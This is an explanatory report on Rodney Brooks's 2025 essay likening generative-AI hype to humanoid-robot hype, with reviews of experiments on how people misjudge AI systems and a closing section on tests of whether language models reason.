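# Rodney Brooks's essay comparing generative AI with humanoid robots

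## What the essay says and the ideas it rests on

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published the short essay *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* on his blog on 5 May 2025. It is sometimes misdated to October 2026. Brooks argues that both technologies attract more excitement and money than they deserve, for much the same reason. Each seems human in some respect, so people credit it with human abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. He expects investors to regret much of what they have spent.

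Generative AI systems produce text, images, video or code after training on large amounts of existing material. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A humanoid robot has a roughly human form, usually with two arms and a head, and moves on legs or wheels.

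Brooks notes that generative AI and humanoid robots both rely on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score. In an earlier essay on machine learning, Brooks explained reinforcement learning with a machine that the British researcher Donald Michie built in 1960 from 304 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position on the board and held coloured beads, one colour per possible move. An operator drew a bead at random and played that move. The operator threw away the drawn beads after a loss, but after a win returned each one to its box with three more of the same colour, which made the winning moves more likely in later games.

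### Brooks's career and what he sells

Brooks grew up in Australia and earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981, according to the author's note in his paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984, directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003, and was founding director of its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007, according to a technology and innovation blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

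Alongside his university posts, Brooks co-founded the company that became iRobot with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner. Its products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Packbot, a tracked military robot. Fernholz writes in the New York Times profile *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics* that Brooks left in 2008, but Brooks mentions in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* that he was still on its board in March 2011. He has also co-founded a venture capital firm for robotics.

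Brooks has long experience with humanoids, with mixed results. Anthony Jules, who runs Brooks's present company, calls the current humanoid craze "kind of his fault". In 1993 Brooks and his graduate students began work on Cog, a humanoid meant to learn from the world around it, when few researchers thought humanoids worth pursuing. In 2008 he co-founded Rethink Robotics, which made Baxter and Sawyer, two factory robots with a head, torso and arms but no legs. Researchers liked them, but factories mostly did not buy them. Industry observers told Fernholz that the mechanics that made the robots safe also made them imprecise. Brooks blames the poor sales on a design too unlike what robot buyers were used to.

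Brooks's company, Robust.AI, sells warehouse robots. He signs *3 Laws of Robotics*, a post on the company's site, as its founder and chief technology officer. The robots roll on wheels and look like shopping carts. Brooks told an interviewer for TechCrunch's *MIT robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks thinks people are vastly overestimating generative AI* (2024) that they have a handlebar so that a worker can grab one and push it when something goes wrong.

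Brooks has a commercial interest in the question because his company, Robust.AI, makes carts. Makers of humanoids offer a competing design for working robots and presumably court many of the same investors, so Robust.AI stands to gain if investment in humanoids falls. The essay's text never names the company, and comes closest to disclosing the interest in a remark about companies that try to hire his staff away. It is hard to say how much to discount his view for this. Brooks turned to carts after a humanoid company of his had struggled, so his opinion may have led to the product rather than the reverse. In his Predictions Scorecard of January 2025, he anticipated a different objection, warning that many readers would distrust his view because he had built more humanoid robots than anyone else.

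Brooks has a smaller stake in generative AI. Somebody once suggested that he direct his warehouse robots through an LLM, and he told TechCrunch that language would only slow things down, since the robots can take orders straight from the warehouse's management software. This is a sound engineering point about warehouses, where language has little to offer, but it is little evidence about office work, which consists largely of language.

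### The seven rows

The essay is built around a table in which Brooks compares generative AI with humanoid robots. His version has only the two middle columns below. This report adds the sorting on the right.

| Row | Generative AI | Humanoid robots | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Big technology companies spend tens of billions of dollars | The same | Fact, with no breakdown or source |
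| 2 | Start-ups reach crazy valuations | The same | Fact, with no company named |
| 3 | Era of big learning | The same | Description |
| 4 | Cloud computing prices universities out | Human labour prices universities out | Fact, with no figures |
| 5 | Promise of cheap white-collar labour | Promise of cheap blue-collar labour | Report of what promoters promise |
| 6 | Human language lures people in | Human appearance lures people in | Explanation |
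| 7 | Performance mistaken for competence; technology that seems magical | Exponentialism; speed of deployment | Explanation |

Brooks cites no sources for his claims about spending. For generative AI, he can at least point to what companies have announced. For humanoids, he concedes that there have been fewer announcements and relies on noticing, as someone with fifty years in robotics, which firms try to poach his employees and which hire his academic friends. That is decent evidence that large firms are recruiting roboticists, but it cannot establish spending of tens of billions of dollars. He also gives no examples in the row on valuations, where he writes that start-ups in both fields have reached valuations in the billions before shipping a product, some of them at the seed stage, which is the first round of outside investment.

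Brooks calls the present period the "era of big learning", in which developers expect a system's abilities to come from training on huge data sets rather than from engineering. He compares this to buying a random horse and training it in the hope that it will behave, instead of designing a car. Researchers are trying to interpret the weights that training produces, but do not yet understand them well. Brooks says that something else will eventually replace this era, as happens with all eras in technology, but he gives no date, so the prediction is hard to disprove.

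The two cases differ in the fourth row. The training data for generative AI already exist as online writing and millions of hours of video, so the money goes to cloud computing and, in some cases, to people who label the data. No such stock of data existed for humanoids, so companies pay people to carry out manual tasks and record them doing so, on video or through gloves that capture finger movements and sometimes forces. Often the person wearing the gloves is also operating a robot, which is known as teleoperation. Brooks says a university cannot keep up in either case.

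Brooks next describes the promise and the lure of each technology. An LLM produces fluent text on nearly any subject, and Brooks likens the effect to "the classic con", in which a fast talker persuades people that there is more to him than there is. People conclude that the model must be able to reason and must know as much as any person, and so could do any office job, because those jobs call for fluency. With a humanoid robot, its human shape alone leads people to assume that it will eventually do whatever a human body does, and they picture cheap manual labour.

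In his brief conclusion, Brooks allows that both technologies may well improve people's lives, but not at the scale or speed their proponents imagine. He predicts that people will regret how much capital they have spent, in both established companies and start-ups. Elsewhere he dates his forecasts and scores them every January, but this one has no date or threshold. It also doesn't separate the technologies' success from their investors' returns, though a technology can succeed while most of the people who financed it lose money.

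In an important footnote to the passage on training data, Brooks writes that he fears recording human movements will not produce robots that can handle objects well. Skill with the hands depends on what happens at the moment of contact and on how a person responds to the forces felt there. The human sense of touch involves at least 18 families of neurons, he writes, and no one is collecting rich data on touch or on how people react to it. The much-praised videos of humanoids grasping things show only "a first draft cartoon manipulation capability". He expanded on this that September in a longer essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

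The footnote matters because most of the main text concerns belief, and explaining why people believe something does not show that they are wrong. An investor dazzled by a fluent chatbot may still have backed the right company. To support his prediction, Brooks needs claims about the machines themselves, and he makes four. The first is that LLMs can only predict likely next words, and so neither reason nor know what is true. The other three, about robots, are that machinery that moves real loads cannot shrink the way circuits did, that physical systems take decades to deploy at scale, and that robots are not getting the data on touch that they would need.

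### The two laws

To explain why people are so easily impressed, Brooks quotes two of his own rules, both from July 2024 posts. One is the first law in Brooks (2024), *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*: people who watch an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its general ability in related areas, and the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". The other two laws help explain the first. Most successful AI products have a person somewhere in the loop whose intelligence makes up for the system's failings, and AI systems used outside a tightly restricted setting face a long tail of rare cases that take decades to find and fix.

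Sometimes the person in the loop is the user, who picks the useful result from a page of search results. In other cases the company keeps the helper out of sight. Brooks describes driverless cars in San Francisco that needed remote assistance every couple of minutes, and supermarkets without checkouts, for which people in India spent an hour or more per customer watching video to see what had gone into the basket. An onlooker who does not know about the helpers credits the machine with their work. In the same post he states flatly that LLMs do not reason "by any reasonable definition of reason". The May 2025 essay repeats the claim in different wording, and neither gives a test for it.

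The other rule comes from Brooks, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*. A robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do and how clever it is, and people will not accept the robot unless it keeps or slightly exceeds that promise. His examples are his own products. The Roomba is a flat disk, low enough to slide under the overhang of kitchen cabinets. Nothing about it suggests that it could climb stairs or clean windows, and it can do neither. Its handle suggests that a person can pick it up, which is true. The Packbot has tracks like a small tank's, which suggest that it can cross rubble. After the 2011 tsunami, Packbots climbed debris-covered stairs inside the wrecked Fukushima reactor buildings and sent back pictures of the pressure gauges.

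The first half of the law applies to investors and the second to customers. Brooks observes that a robot that looks more capable than it is may well win funding, because investors believe that the abilities will come in time. Customers find out that the abilities are missing and do not buy again. In January 2025 Brooks used the law to predict how "the humanoid fever will break", with the second half driving away the money that the first half brought in.

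The essay does not mention a difference between the two laws. The AI law describes people judging a system's abilities from something they have seen it do, such as write a good letter, whereas the robotics law describes people judging a robot's abilities from its shape alone. Brooks made this point himself in the January scorecard, where he called the appeal of humanoids the same mistake "without even waiting for the performance part!" By his own account, belief in humanoids therefore has the weaker basis, since a person who overrates an LLM is at least extrapolating from evidence.

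### The four errors

The last row of the table draws on *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017), a much longer piece on seven ways predictions about AI go wrong. MIT Technology Review ran an edited version a month later. The three that the 2025 essay leaves aside are overestimating a technology in the short run while underestimating it in the long run, being misled by "suitcase words" such as "learn" that carry many meanings, and imagining, as Hollywood does, that one invention arrives and nothing else changes.

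Brooks argues that people mistake performance for competence when they see a machine do one task well and assume it has the wider abilities of a person who could do that task. The assumption is usually safe with people. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions, Brooks points out, it is reasonable to ask the same stranger how to pay on the bus. His example of the mistake is a program that labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who said that could also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw it, and whether a three-month-old can play. The labelling programs of 2017 could not answer these questions, or take questions at all.

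The example is out of date, because by May 2025 chatbots that accept images could answer all of those questions. The warning still applies, since a system may do one thing well and a similar thing poorly, but the size of that gap has to be measured separately for each kind of system. Brooks was writing about image labellers and game-playing programs when he described AI in general as "incredibly narrow".

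**Technology that seems magical.** The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke held that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Brooks imagines bringing Isaac Newton forward in time to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone that glows, plays church music and displays Newton's own annotated copy of his *Principia*. Although Newton had split white light with a prism, he could not explain the device, so he could not know its limits. He might suppose that it would run forever without charging, or that because it gave light without fire, it could also turn lead into gold. Brooks concludes that once people treat a future technology as magic, no evidence can refute what they say about it.

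Brooks's story about Newton and the phone has a weakness as an explanation of hype. Brooks also asks whether Newton would guess that the phone could instantly connect him to people anywhere in the world, and presumably Newton would not. Someone who doesn't understand how a device works will miss things it can do as well as imagine things it can't, so ignorance of the mechanism is a reason for wide uncertainty in both directions. Some other factor has to explain why guesses about LLMs should be too high.

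**Exponentialism** is Brooks's name for the error of assuming that a trend will keep multiplying at a steady rate, or that one technology will follow another's curve. The model everyone has in mind is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore used four data points to project that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. The doubling continued for about fifty years, though it slowed to once every two years or more. Brooks attributes this to an unusual property of digital circuits. They only need to detect whether a charge is present, so they still work when engineers repeatedly halve the number of electrons, until quantum effects interfere. He says an exponential trend can fail because the halving reaches a physical limit, customers stop wanting more, or the process was never exponential in the first place.

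For the second he has a story against himself. While raising money for his MIT laboratory he used to show sponsors how much music storage about $400 bought in an iPod: 10 gigabytes in 2003, then 20, 40, 80, and 160 in 2007. The figures fit a perfect curve,

storage in gigabytes = 10 × 2^(year − 2003),

which gives roughly 160,000 gigabytes for 2017. The best iPod on sale that year had 128, fewer than the model of ten years before. Once the device could hold anyone's whole music collection, nobody would pay for more. Brooks had put the extrapolation in print, too. His column in MIT Technology Review (2004) worked from just two of those data points and reckoned that, if the doubling held up, people would carry 20 million gigabytes in their pockets twenty years later.

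In 2025 Brooks applies the argument to robots. He writes that chip designers were able to halve the number of electrons in a circuit's current about twenty-two times, reducing it by a factor of 2^22, or about four million. But a robot that lifts a box has to exert enough force to lift it. He thinks today's robots are "perhaps, just perhaps" four times as large as they need to be, so he allows that their price could eventually fall by a factor of four. That is nowhere near enough to reach the labour costs of pennies per hour that enthusiasts forecast. Brooks had set a stricter limit four months earlier, when he wrote that designers might halve the size of a motor once but certainly not twice. The difference between two and four hardly matters next to a factor of four million, but it suggests that neither number comes from a calculation.

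**Speed of deployment.** Brooks argues that new technology spreads more slowly than its inventors expect, especially when it involves hardware that somebody has already paid for. When he wrote the essay, the US Air Force was still flying the B-52H bomber, introduced in 1961, and planned to keep it until at least 2040. Factories ran on controllers that imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s, and Tesla was advertising that day for technicians to maintain them. His main example is the driverless car. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres per hour, but thirty years later driverless vehicles were still not in general use.

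The 2025 essay brings that example up to date. Brooks took his first ride in a self-driving car from Waymo, Google's sister company, on a Californian freeway in 2012. Thirteen years on he could ride in a driverless car only in a handful of American cities, and only within fixed boundaries. (He puts his 2012 ride 22 years after Dickmanns's first motorway drives. By the date in his own 2017 essay it was 25.)

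The examples rest on a rule of thumb, the third of Brooks's laws of robotics. Under this rule, a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and each further nine of reliability takes another decade. Brooks says real work requires four to six nines. Taken literally, that puts useful humanoids at least twenty to forty years beyond the first convincing demonstration, and at the start of 2025 he thought they had hardly reached the demonstration stage. The rule summarizes his long experience, and he offers no data set to support it.

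### Why each technology gets two errors

Brooks judges the hype in each field to be "largely driven" by two of the four errors, but he does not explain why he divides them this way. His earlier statements do not support such a neat division. In the January scorecard, the essay's direct forerunner, he blamed all four errors for the excitement about both LLMs and humanoids, and Wladawsky-Berger summarised his view that way at the time.

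Brooks had earlier criticized generative AI for exponentialism. He told TechCrunch in June 2024 that people assume that if the fourth version of ChatGPT is this good, the fifth, sixth and seventh will be better by similar leaps. In the scorecard, he accused the backers of LLMs of reasoning that because larger networks had worked better than small ones, still larger ones would work better again. He also saw slow deployment outside hardware. The replacement for the internet's addressing system was supposed to take over by about 2003, but in 2024 the old version still carried more than half of the world's traffic. In the 2025 essay, the law about a robot's appearance describes a version of the error that the table attributes only to generative AI.

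Still, the split can be defended. Brooks's best argument against exponential trends is about mass and force, so it applies to robots but not to software. LLMs run on chips, the one product that did become exponentially cheaper. To argue against exponential progress in LLMs, he would need his third kind of failure, a process that was never exponential to begin with. He made that argument in 2017, when he called the success of deep learning "an isolated event" that took thirty years to prepare, with no law to predict when the next would come. That claim is about the pace of research and is much harder to defend than one about the weight of a motor. Leaving it out keeps the essay short and its physical argument simple.

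It also leaves the case against generative AI with very little support. Brooks gives limits on humanoids that would hold whatever anyone believed about the machines. For LLMs, he gives two reasons why people misjudge them and only one claim about the models themselves, that they predict likely next words and cannot reason. That claim fits poorly with other things he has written. In January 2025 he granted that LLMs seem "miraculously" to infer some sort of representation that is partly independent of any one human language. In the essay's second paragraph, he also says that both fields depend on reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards answers that score well, and these need not be the most likely continuation of a text. If the claim is wrong, or if more training can supply what the models lack, the essay contains no second argument against them.

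## Experiments on how people judge machines that talk or look human

Brooks offers no experiments to support his claim that fluent language and human form lead people to overrate machines. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have run several relevant ones, mostly with chatbots. The results support the idea that people judge an AI system much as they would a person. The same habit also makes people underrate AI, which the essay doesn't mention.

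### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested something close to Brooks's law about judging a system's wider ability from one task. They asked paid online participants how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the LLM had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects from law to logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 judgements.

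When the researchers paired questions at random, seeing the answer to one usually did not change people's estimate for the other, and the researchers had to search for pairs that would. People were also more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, with chances of 46% and 32% in a model fitted to the data. This does not look much like observers inferring general ability from a single success. Still, one answer to an exam question tells people little about an unnamed system, and an hour of good conversation may well impress them more.

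Generalising from what a model does well can mislead people. Vafa and colleagues imagine an LLM that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees it handle the harder subject will trust it with the easier one, and may end up with more errors than someone using a weaker model that can plainly do only arithmetic. In one of the real cases they found, people who saw the model Llama-2 solve an economics problem about savings became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it then got wrong.

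The researchers went on to score eight LLMs on how well people's expectations matched their results. Let *y* be 1 if the LLM answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *b* be the probability of a correct answer that a person would give. The score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

averaged over many questions and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α sets the cost of trusting a wrong answer. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. With α at 99, which describes a user who relies on an LLM only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379, and the much smaller model Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence.

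A gap of 0.013 over 500 sampled pairs of questions is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as the values of *b* came from a small language model trained to imitate the participants. Also, when α is 99, nearly all of the score's weight falls on questions that the LLM gets wrong. Someone who gave every question a 62% chance of being answered correctly would score about 0.39 on a model that was right 80% of the time, while underrating it by 18 percentage points. So the experiment is better evidence that people cannot tell which questions an LLM will fail than that they rate it too highly overall.

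An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), supports Brooks more directly. Participants overestimated how well AI systems would perform relative to themselves. They also expected a system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that such mistakes come from "human projection", the assumption that what is hard for a person is hard for an AI. They took 414 mathematics problems from an international school test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, against 67% for the average person, and its failures were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Yet the 911 participants asked to predict its results expected it to do worse on the problems that are hard for people.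 As difficulty rose, their estimates fell about half as steeply as those of 222 participants predicting another person's results (coefficients of 0.32 and 0.65). Participants' opinion of ChatGPT fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose more after a success on a hard problem.

This is close to what Brooks calls mistaking performance for competence, except that people can underestimate competence as well as overestimate it. They give an LLM too much credit when it passes a business school exam and too little when it miscounts the letters in "strawberry".

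People seem to project human preferences onto AI, as well as human abilities. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of decision problems, such as how to divide a sum of money. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. The study didn't test whether people overrate AI's skills, so it bears only on the half of Brooks's explanation that concerns apparent humanness.

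None of these experiments varied how fluent the machine was. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came closer in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, a study with 301 participants. Each participant read an LLM's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had to rely on the explanations. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the chance that an answer was correct. Participants rated a correct answer above an incorrect one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models had internally assigned to their own answers ranked the correct one higher about 75% of the time.

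The researchers then varied the explanations. Long ones, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of the answer. The added length did not help people spot errors. This is the best experimental support for Brooks's fast talker, since the participants were responding to the amount of talk. However, their confidence fell sharply when the explanation began with a statement that the LLM was not sure. Developers can train a model to admit uncertainty in this way, which a con man would not do.

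The size of the overconfidence is harder to interpret. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' own confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. People used to a chatbot that is usually right would look overconfident on these questions even if their everyday trust was about right. The models are also old as of December 2026, and users have since had years more practice.

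### Ignorance and magic

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) test much of Brooks's explanation about seemingly magical technology and quote the same line from Arthur C. Clarke.

In one of their seven studies, 1,006 American adults took a 25-question test on AI. They then rated their agreement with statements such as AI "seems like wizardry", and said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do five jobs, including designing a business plan and making up a funny story. People who scored lower on the test found AI more magical and leaned more towards choosing it over a person. With ten fewer correct answers, ratings of magic were about 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale, and preferences were about one point closer to the AI end of their scale. The sense of magic statistically accounted for part of the difference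 in preference.

So far this is what Brooks would expect. But in another study, researchers gave 1,000 participants a 17-question test of their knowledge of AI and also asked how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song and piloting a plane. On seven-point scales, people who scored one standard deviation (2.3 questions) lower on the test rated AI, on average, 0.3 points more magical but 0.16 points less capable. They also feared it more. People who know little about AI apparently want it because it amazes them, not because they think it can do more.

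This contradicts a step in Brooks's argument, which depends on the sense of magic raising people's estimates of what the technology can do. The sense of magic may still raise demand, and demand alone can feed a boom. Another study in the series supports his more general idea that the technology attracts people because it seems human. When tasks seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour, participants who knew less about AI were keener to give them to an AI. For tasks that seemed to need only logic or calculation, those who knew more were keener.

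All of these are correlations. Tully and colleagues did not teach some people about AI and leave others untaught. They also had no correct answers to check the capability ratings against, so the better-informed group may have been the one that was wrong. That possibility partly fits Brooks's essay, which accuses academics, venture capitalists and founders of believing in a hidden reasoning system inside LLMs, though many of them know exactly how the models work. He says they "keep forgetting how it works", which is different from ignorance and can't be tested with a quiz.

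### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Expertise gave little protection in a trial that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, was running when Brooks published his essay. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks. The programmers were working on large public software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. For each task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor called Cursor. The effect of AI was

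*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

adjusted for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be.

Beforehand, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts who knew the study's design were further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting a cut of 38%.

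The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the real times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so their mistake was specifically about what AI contributed. Screen recordings suggest how they could have missed it. With AI allowed, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some also said the work took less effort, which may well have made the time seem shorter.

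Brooks's law describes a snap judgement, and this evidence strengthens his case by showing that people can misjudge AI's effect on their work even after many hours of using it. The developers knew their code intimately and were still about 40 percentage points out. The evidence is weaker in another way, because they were judging their own speed and nothing in the trial shows that fluent language misled them. The trial also had only sixteen participants, and Becker and colleagues warn that newcomers to a project, or people starting a new one, might gain a lot. One participant, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, admitted to holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

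*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time taken by the ten programmers who returned from the first trial by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For the 47 newcomers the estimate was 4%, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour. METR (2026) therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger, but regards the data as very weak evidence of how much larger.

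Other evidence also suggests that the slowdown is out of date. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined 300 million records of work at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the output of finished software rose by less, partly because colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. A programmer in such a firm who correctly reported writing code faster could still misjudge how much the firm had gained. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) compared people using two AI models to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in eight.

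It is less clear whether people still overestimate their gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and it did not measure working times to compare with the claims. METR knew of only one study, its own first trial, that had collected both beliefs and measurements from the same people.

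### Names, voices and bodies

Brooks's law of robotics is about bodies, so to test it directly, researchers would show people equally capable robots with different shapes, ask what they expected, and then see how they felt after watching the robots work. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a similar experiment with software, varying how human the presentation was rather than the shape of a body.

Participants in one experiment made 60 choices about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and the instructions described it as an agent that does things. For the other 58, it was a nameless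 "black box". By the end, 34% of the first group gave every problem to the AI, including the easy ones, which people solved more often, compared with 15% of the second group. The researchers had chosen the success rates to make this mistake as likely as possible, so the difference between the groups matters more than either percentage.

If a name and a typing effect can do that, a head and two arms may do more, though this is an inference from software to machinery. Human projection would also make people misread videos of humanoids. Somersaults are hard for people and folding a shirt is easy, so viewers who see a robot do a somersault would assume it could fold a shirt. Engineers have no reason to expect that, because a somersault, unlike folding a shirt, needs no sense of touch.

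The second half of the law, about disappointed customers, also has a parallel in software. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real exchanges in which Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children, had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but only some of the mistakes were ones a person might make. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, a person might mistakenly explain where in the car to install one, but would be unlikely to give advice on baby food. Trust fell by 75% more after the less human mistakes, and 39% of the parents then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more human ones.

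### People who underrate AI

The parents who gave up on Dewey were probably making a mistake, since most of its answers were highly useful. They took an odd failure as a sign of general incompetence, which it usually is in a person. Brooks blames hype on this habit of judging machines as if they were people, but here it made the parents too pessimistic.

Other research points the same way. In slides from October 2025, Tully and colleagues summarise decades of research on "algorithm aversion", a general preference for human decisions over algorithmic ones, which can lead companies and customers to use AI less than they should. Most of the work they cite is older than today's chatbots. Preferring a person also doesn't always mean misjudging ability, since someone may believe that a program would judge a job application more accurately and still want a person to read it.

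Some expert forecasts have been too low as well. The AI Futures Project expects AI to transform the world sooner than most forecasters do. Yet in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the speed at which AI was accelerating AI research "very unexpected". They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. No such system existed when they wrote, so they were revising a forecast before its outcome was known, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible. Still, the revision suggests that enthusiasts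 do not always overestimate AI progress. In METR's first trial, by contrast, machine learning specialists' forecasts were too high by nearly 60 percentage points.

Brooks can grant all this and still say that many investors are overrating LLMs and humanoids. The experiments make that plausible, but they leave the machines' real abilities open. Suppose that people would believe an LLM can reason whether or not it can. By the usual rule for weighing evidence,

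odds that it can reason, given the belief = prior odds × (chance of the belief if it can ÷ chance of the belief if it cannot).

If people are equally likely to hold the belief either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Investors' enthusiasm is then not evidence for or against the technology.

METR's two trials come close to a real example. In early 2025, the programmers wrongly believed that AI was saving them 20% of their time. Within about a year, the best estimate was that it saved 18% for programmers who returned for the second trial, though the confidence interval was wide and the sample had changed. If that estimate is roughly right, better tools had made the old belief nearly true, although the programmers had not become any better at judging them.

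## Tests of whether language models can reason

Brooks claims that LLMs cannot reason or know which statements are true, and have "only the ability to predict likely next words". He gives no test for this claim, so any verdict depends on the choice of test. A reasonable test is whether a model can reach a correct answer that nobody had written down before, through steps that depend on one another. One clear success would refute the claim, because Brooks denies the ability altogether. Failures cannot prove him right, but they show how far people can rely on the models.

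### Predicting the next word

An LLM reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the text is "Anna has 17 boxes of 6 eggs, so the number of eggs is", and suppose for simplicity that only three continuations are possible: 102, 96 and 23, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The rule is

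probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens,

which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. If the text in fact continues with 102, the model incurs a penalty of −ln 0.67, or about 0.4. Had it put only 24% on the right answer, the penalty would have been 1.4. Training nudges the weights so that the penalty falls, then moves on to the next piece of text. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

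Brooks describes this mechanism correctly, but the mechanism doesn't determine what the network computes to produce its scores. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another. A network that had only stored the products it had seen would keep incurring penalties on new ones, unlike a network that had learned to multiply. Training favours whatever lowers the penalty, which could be real multiplication, a rough rule for guessing the size of the answer, or a mixture. Only testing the network or looking inside it can show which it learned.

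By May 2025 the leading models had also been through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, usually with a long stretch of working before each answer, and a program scores them. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable. The quantity to maximise is no longer the probability of text that people wrote but

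expected score = sum over attempts of (probability of the attempt × its score).

The model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But a token's probability now means something closer to how likely it is to lead to a right answer, and is no longer an estimate of how likely a person would be to write it next.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) credit it with bringing the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 level with OpenAI's o1. They also compared reasoning models, which have had such training, with models that have not. They gave both the same amount of computation and counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. The two groups did about equally well on an older set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning models did better on the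 2024 edition of an American school contest and had a larger lead on the 2025 edition. Reasoning models may be better at hard problems, or the older questions may have leaked into all the models' training data. There is some support for the second explanation, because people did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

To avoid leaked questions, the Apple team used puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The team ran each model 25 times at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

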